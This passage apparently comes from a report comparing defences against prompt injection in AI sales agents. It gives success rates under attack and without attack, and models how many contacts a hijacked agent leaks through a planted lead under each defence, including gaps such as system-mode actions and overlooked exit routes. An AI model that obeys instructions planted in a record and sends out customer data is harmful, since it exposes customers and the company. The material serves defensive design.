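| SEAgent, everyday tasks | 73.0% | 68.3% | About a third more tokens |
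| APPA, office workflows | 90.0–92.5% | 88.0–90.0% | No figure |

The MetaPermit and CaMeL figures come from tasks under attack, and the SPA and SEAgent figures from tasks with no attack. A hijacked agent often fails at its real task, so blocking attacks can raise its success rate. On AgentDojo's office tasks, MetaPermit raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 65.2% to 77.1%. A company that attackers rarely target would see little of that benefit but still lose the legitimate work that the checks block.

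The drop in task success depends heavily on the kind of work. MetaPermit lowered MiniMax-M2.7's success rate by less than three percentage points on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn's shopping, daily-life and programming tasks, it lowered Qwen3-235B's success rate from 45–69% to 9–19%. These tasks often contain useful instructions from third parties, which MetaPermit has difficulty distinguishing from planted ones. APPA reduced success only slightly because its designers knew the workflows and wrote suitable policies.

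Some sales tasks, such as summarising a lead or logging a call, are predictable enough for a narrow permission, but a question such as "Why are renewals down in the north?" is not. If the system refuses that question, the salesperson can still open the records and find the answer herself, though it takes more of her time.

### Four defences at the invented company

In the table's scenario, the company leaves its contacts open to all employees, and a hijacked agent runs for an hour with no limit on how much data it can send out. The planted lead counts as one of the contacts, and each defence is applied on its own.

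| Defence | Contacts lost through an ordinary salesperson's agent | Contacts lost if the employee has View All Records | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,000 | 144,000 | None |
| Private sharing | 500 | 144,000 | Employees can't look up colleagues' customers, for example during holidays |
| Agent limited to the current lead | 1 | 1 | The agent can't compare customers, find duplicates or report on sales |
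| Limit of 200 contacts an hour | 200 | 200 | A mailing to 500 contacts takes two hours to prepare |
| Exit channel fully blocked | 0 | 0 | The agent can't email customers, post messages or show outside links and images |

Limiting the agent to the current lead gives the attacker almost nothing, because the agent can read only the record the attacker wrote. The attacker might still get internal notes that employees have added to it. Unlike private sharing, this limit doesn't restrict employees' own access, but it works only if every action enforces it. A custom action running in system mode could still return other customers' records.

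Blocking the exit channel has the best figure in the table but the least margin for error. If the company overlooks one route, the loss can return to 144,000 contacts, or as many as that route can carry. The block also doesn't prevent harmful edits, whereas an agent limited to the current lead could alter only that record. The hourly limit would help against such edits only if it counted changes as well as reads.

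The company could recover much of the lost work by using separate sessions. One agent would read the full text of a single lead and draft a reply. Another would answer questions about all customers from fields such as deal size and closing date, without reading free text or sending anything. The second agent would also have to skip names and company names, because strangers type those into the web form and even 80 characters can hold a short instruction.
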